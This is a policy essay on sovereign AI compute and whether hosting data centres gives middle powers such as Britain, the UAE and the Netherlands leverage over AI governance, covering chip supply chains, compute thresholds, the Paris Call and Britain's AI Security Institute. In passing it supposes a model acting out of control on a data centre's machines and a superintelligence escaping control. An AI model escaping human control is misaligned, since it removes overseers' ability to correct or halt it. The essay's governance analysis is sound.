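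Even a small machine could meet many of a government's needs in an emergency. Suppose a group of eight Isambard-AI chips can produce 3,000 tokens a second with a large open-weight model. The whole machine would then produce about 176 billion tokens a day, or 350,000 for each of half a million civil servants. That is plenty for drafting, translation and search, but not for teams of AI agents, which can use many millions of tokens a day each. The researchers who normally use the machine would also have to stop using it.

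The critics are right that a public machine unable to buy new chips would fall behind the largest sites in frontier training within a year or two. But if sovereign compute only has to run without another state's permission, Isambard-AI qualifies for as long as its hardware lasts, while the Abu Dhabi cloud does not because Oracle runs it. Without buying any chips, the emirate could come closer to qualifying by training its own staff to run the service, holding the encryption keys and stocking spare parts.

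## Policy arguments: compute and influence over AI governance

Britain can run Isambard-AI without another state's permission, but this gives it no say over the models that American companies train in Indiana or Tennessee. Supporters of hosting large data centres often want that say too, and argue that a country with frontier compute on its soil could help decide how developers test their models and when they have to stop. Few governments have yet tried to use a data centre as leverage in this way.

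### Why governments reach for compute

An AI developer needs algorithms, data, skilled people and chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, and people can move abroad. Chips are physical and limited in number, so governments can track where they are and who owns them, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful, general AI.

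Large sites are hard to hide, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images and grid companies know who has asked for hundreds of megawatts. Regulators can also count the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. If an H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision, Isambard-AI would reach that number in about 53 days and New Carlisle in about ten hours.

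Governments can withhold chips because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC needs. Cutting off supply from any one of these companies would slow most of the world's AI developers.

Compute has two weaknesses as a tool of governance. First, satellite images show how much power a site can use but not what its chips are doing, and the same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next. Second, compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. At the recent pace of improvement, a developer three years from now will be able to match today's 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model with two days of computing on Isambard-AI. Rules based on compute therefore suit the newest and largest models, but within a few years they no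 longer reliably cover models of a given capability.

### What a state can do with a site, and without one

| Power | Needs a site on its soil? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the machines | yes | inspectors need the developer's records to learn what is running |
| License the site, with conditions | yes | the developer can build elsewhere |
| Tax the site | yes | the company can book its profits in another country |
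| Halt the site | yes | the developer can resume from a saved copy abroad |
| Set rules for models sold in its market | no | the rules may miss models that a company uses only internally |
| Test models before release | no | without a law, the developer has to agree |
| Withhold chips or chipmaking equipment | no | few states have any to withhold |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in the country. Only part of a data center's cost is sunk, because the owner could in principle ship the IT equipment abroad. At a 1 GW site, the buildings and power equipment that have to stay would cost roughly $8 billion, about a fifth of the total. The host government has more leverage while powered buildings are scarce, because the owner would have trouble finding somewhere else to run the chips.

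A host country is in the best position to set conditions when it has something the developer wants, such as an early grid connection. Britain's Data Centre Covenant already trades priority access for commitments on energy costs, local investment and jobs. Ministers could add a safety condition, such as requiring developers to tell the AI Security Institute before starting a training run above a set size, but developers might then choose France instead.

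The power to halt a site is the easiest to overrate. Cutting the electricity stops a training run in seconds, but a developer with a similar site elsewhere could resume from its latest saved copy and lose only a few days. *Keep the Future Human* argues more generally that companies can usually get around a local ban by moving. Halting a site would matter more in an emergency, such as a model acting out of control on those machines, or if the developer had no other site of that size.

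A state without a large compute site can still regulate what companies sell to its citizens. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. This power grows with the size of the market, so the EU has more of it than Britain. Companies can respond by withholding a product.

### Hosting as protection against a cut-off

Europe 2031 argues that if a continent owns a meaningful share of the world's compute, foreign governments and companies will "think twice" before restricting its access to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a bloc to OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a single-digit share of world supply could do real damage if its hosts could credibly take it offline.

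Growth in supply limits that damage. World AI capacity is growing about 2.2 times a year, so if 5% of it went offline, about three and a half weeks of growth would replace it. By 2031, when Europe 2031 expects growth of 25% a year, replacement would take nearly three months. These averages understate the harm because the loss would fall on the few companies using those sites, which would have no spare machines. The threat is much weaker for Britain alone, because its likely 1 to 1.5 GW of AI sites in 2030 would be at most 0.5% of the forecast world total, or about eight days of growth.

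The argument in Europe 2031 is about compute that a continent owns, but the forecast counts all sites on European soil, whoever owns them. OPEC governments mostly control their oil, whereas a European government that shut down a Microsoft site would be breaking the law it relies on to attract investment, unless the site's licence gave it the power to do so.

Foreign ownership could help with deterrence, however. Twenty gigawatts of AI sites would cost about $760 billion, and American companies with that much at stake would lobby hard in Washington against a cut-off that invited retaliation. This seems the best version of the argument, and it works for Europe acting together, with a share of compute several times larger than any single country is likely to reach.

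### Guaranteed imports and modest national models

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thinks they should not try to build compute for frontier models. He argues that they need access to the best models, because their companies will compete with firms that use them and their security services will face attackers whose models are nearly as good. But he thinks they are too far behind on capital, energy, chips and talent to build such models themselves. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) reached the same conclusion for Britain, but recommended enough domestic compute to protect sensitive data and keep essential services running.

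Leicht proposes "compute for access" deals, in which a government helps a foreign developer build data centres and gets guaranteed access to its models in return. The guarantees should cover private firms as well as ministries. He separates three risks that such deals have to address:

- **Price rises.** A country can protect itself by making it easy to switch suppliers.
- **Rationing.** Exporters may divert scarce computing to their own training runs or domestic customers. Buying from providers in several countries helps, as does some domestic compute for running models.
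- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht thinks nobody can remove this risk at an acceptable price, but secure national sites and a second-tier developer in a friendly country would soften it. He suggests that Mistral could be a joint fallback for European allies.

A fallback model costs little compared with a frontier site. At October 2026 rental prices for H100 chips, the computing for the large model that SK Telecom trained in South Korea would have cost about $5 million to $7 million, though staff, experiments and failed runs would add a lot more. Leicht worries about the politics, because a government that has paid for a national champion may force its civil servants and companies to use a worse product, and may put off negotiating for a better one.

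A contract binds the company but not its government, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Leicht calls a full cut-off a nuclear option because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility, but the June order was smaller and ended within three weeks. Buying from several developers would have protected customers from that order, which covered only Anthropic, but not from an American policy aimed at their country, because nearly all the best suppliers are American.

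Leicht's plan also does more to secure access to models than influence over them. A large customer could ask for the right to test a model before release, but a government that depends on the supplier is in a weak position to insist on it.

### Scarce inputs

Chatham House describes four routes for middle powers: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other middle powers, and hedging between suppliers. Specialising gives the most direct leverage, because a country that controls an essential input can affect developers everywhere, while a country that hosts data centres can only stop the machines on its territory. ASML, for example, gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than it could get from building data centres.

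The Netherlands would find it hard to use ASML as leverage against the United States. The American government pressed the Dutch for years to restrict ASML's sales to China, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington its own legal claim to control their export. So far the Netherlands has mostly used its leverage to support American policy. Refusing to sell machines would also work slowly, because those already in factories would keep printing chips. Withholding repairs and spare parts would work faster.

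These objections weaken the case but do not defeat it. Washington had to negotiate with The Hague, but it can order an American company to switch off a model without such negotiations. The larger problem is that most countries have no equivalent of ASML. Chatham House recommends picking one or two niches, blocking foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trading specialised capabilities for long-term access to models.

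The paper uses Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a cautionary example and calls it a major strategic loss for Britain. This argument is only partly convincing. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to supply vast amounts of computing, and British investors would probably not have paid for it. But a government with a veto over the sale could have asked for something in return for approving it.

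### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains under American leadership. The United States faces crowded grids and growing local opposition, and the Gulf doesn't generate enough electricity to make up the shortfall. Gulf countries generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, against 4,300 TWh in the United States and 9,500 TWh in China. Among the democracies, Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking equipment, and South Korea makes chips.

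Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue on safety grounds that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, and that a close race pushes everyone to cut corners. A clear democratic lead would leave more room for caution, and members could also agree on common rules for testing and reporting incidents. They say they want to change who leads without speeding up the whole build-out.

A coalition that depends on American chips, capital and companies may leave its members little say, as the June order showed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that a bloc without the United States would lack the scale to compete, and they suggest that Washington negotiate export rules with its allies instead of imposing them. The November 2026 licensing rule treats Britain, France, Canada and Japan better than Malaysia or the UAE, but the United States wrote it alone. Allies would have more reason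 to trust the coalition if an agreement limited American orders too.

Some people would rather middle powers pool their resources without a superpower. In November 2025, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and others called for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Money is a serious obstacle, because paying for 1 GW of IT power would take about fourteen governments, each spending as much as Britain's whole Compute Roadmap.

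### Joint pressure to slow the race

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that middle powers could work together to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. If such a system escaped control, Britain or Japan would suffer as much as the country that built it, so they have as strong a reason to prevent it. Between them, middle powers have large markets and several essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they would not need frontier compute to use both as leverage.

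*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shares the goal but starts with the United States and China, which it treats as essential parties. It expects an agreement between them to be enough to bring in or suppress other developers, and warns that if only the cautious countries stop, the others will carry on. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) similarly argues that Britain can use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both superpowers to agree.

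The disagreement is about whether the superpowers could come to want a pause themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the common assumption that pausing goes against a state's self-interest, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing defeats its own purpose.

Outside pressure could matter when two states both want to pause an AI race but neither can trust the other to keep to an agreement. Suppose each state values winning at 100, losing control of the technology at −1,000, and a pause at zero. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the risk of losing control is half as large. Both states are then better off pausing together than racing together if the risk when both race exceeds 5%. But if that risk is below 20%, either state would gain by breaking the pause and racing alone. They therefore face this problem when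 the risk is between 5% and 20%.

If middle powers threatened trade penalties worth 50 against any state that breaks the pause, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 10%. The range in which a state is tempted to cheat would shrink from 5–20% to 5–10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that middle powers could make an agreement more stable without being able to force one. The effect also depends on what leaders believe about the risk, and penalties of this size would change nothing if Washington and Beijing put it at 1%.

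This position conflicts with the first one. A country that had spent years attracting a frontier site would have jobs, tax revenue and bargaining power that depended on the race it was trying to slow.

### What wider hosting does to concentration

More hosts could mean American companies running sites in more countries, or it could mean more countries with developers able to compete at the frontier, and the two outcomes have very different effects.

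American-owned sites abroad give more governments legal authority over some of the world's compute, though they add little to the total and leave the ownership of AI as concentrated as before. A British regulator could inspect a site in Lincolnshire but would need an invitation to visit one in Indiana. If several host countries required the same safety tests, developers would find them harder to avoid.

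Without such an agreement, more hosts could lead to weaker rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how American developers escape local obstacles by choosing friendlier states, and countries competing for sites would give them the same option. A host has much less bargaining power when developers can choose among ten good locations than when it is the only one.

Dispersal also makes verification harder. If the 373 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031 were in sites of 2 GW each, inspectors would have about 190 to watch. In sites of 200 MW, they would have almost 1,900, spread across more countries, each of which would have to give them access. Dispersal would give more governments control over a site, but splitting a training run between countries would weaken each government's power to halt it. If ten equal sites shared a run and one government shut its site down, the developer could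 continue at about nine-tenths of the speed, provided the training method tolerated the loss.

Rival developers would reduce concentration much more, but they would also add competitors to a race and parties to any agreement. Seven states that want to check on each other have 21 relationships to verify, compared with one for two states. Still, a world with two or three frontier developers depends heavily on the judgement of a few executives and governments, and another capable democracy would be some insurance if one of them failed.

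Middle powers are unlikely to produce rival frontier developers this decade, and an American company would probably conduct any frontier training run in the UAE or Britain. For now, hosting compute in more countries mainly means more American sites abroad. This would improve governance slightly if host countries agreed on common conditions, and possibly not at all if they competed for investment.

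### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and said the text remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary took part.

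If hosting compute gave states influence over AI governance, the largest hosts might be expected to lead such efforts.

| State | Largest known AI site, late 2026 | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,246 MW | no |
| Malaysia | 473 MW | no |
| UAE | 200 MW, in commissioning | no |
| Britain | 88 MW | yes |
| France | 44 MW, with Béthune opening | yes |
| Norway | 42 MW | yes |
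| Australia | 41 MW | no |

The three largest hosts in the table stayed out. The UAE did join dozens of countries at the Paris Peace Forum in signing a separate declaration on protecting children from untested AI models (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)). Its data centres have instead brought it privileged access to American AI. Chatham House treats the UAE as a model of deliberate alignment, in which it gave up hopes of technological independence for that access, and warns that states on this route may have to accept the superpower's standards even when they dislike them.

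Britain offers a cleaner test, because its compute changed little while its position reversed. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. By November 2026 it had a new prime minister but still no frontier site, and it signed the later Paris text. Britain also held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a month after Oxford researchers found only older AI chips in its public cloud regions. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Frontier Safety Commitments, which the later Paris text cites, and still had no known major cluster two years afterward. Governments have not needed much compute to host summits and draft texts.

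But signing a declaration is weak evidence of influence, and the Paris Call requires little. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The text has no deadlines, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. Published versions also differ on priorities. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it.

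The declaration never mentions chips or data centres, so it gives host states no role. Its signatories could have promised to inspect large sites on their territory or to share records of large training runs. Few of them yet have sites where this would matter, which somewhat supports the view that compute would give them more to offer.

Only the American government stopped a frontier model in 2026, and it did so through its authority over the company that made the model. This suggests that jurisdiction over developers matters more than hosting compute, but the United States has both, so it is unclear from this case what either would achieve alone.

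### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's strongest claim to influence is the AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. Empty land in Lincolnshire would not have secured that role. On the Paris call, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the institute's expertise and said AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed that their institutes would share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards, and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

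Testing AI models suits a middle power because it requires skilled people and access to a model, but far less computing than training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who make the strongest case for hosting, also expect joint safety research to centre on countries with well-resourced institutes, naming the United States and Britain. Developers benefit too, since a respected outside test can reassure customers and regulators.

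This kind of access is vulnerable because it depends on companies' goodwill. A company may welcome testers who find flaws it can fix, but be less welcoming to those who want to delay a release. Britain tested Fable 5, but this gave it no known part in the June decision. The institute influences how developers measure risk much more than what they do with the results.

Parliament could strengthen Britain's AI Security Institute without any new data centres by giving it a legal right to test the most capable models before companies sell them in Britain. Companies might respond by releasing their best models there later, or not at all. Hosting data centres could give Britain a second source of leverage if ministers made the same tests a condition of priority grid access, but only over developers that want to build there enough to accept the tests.
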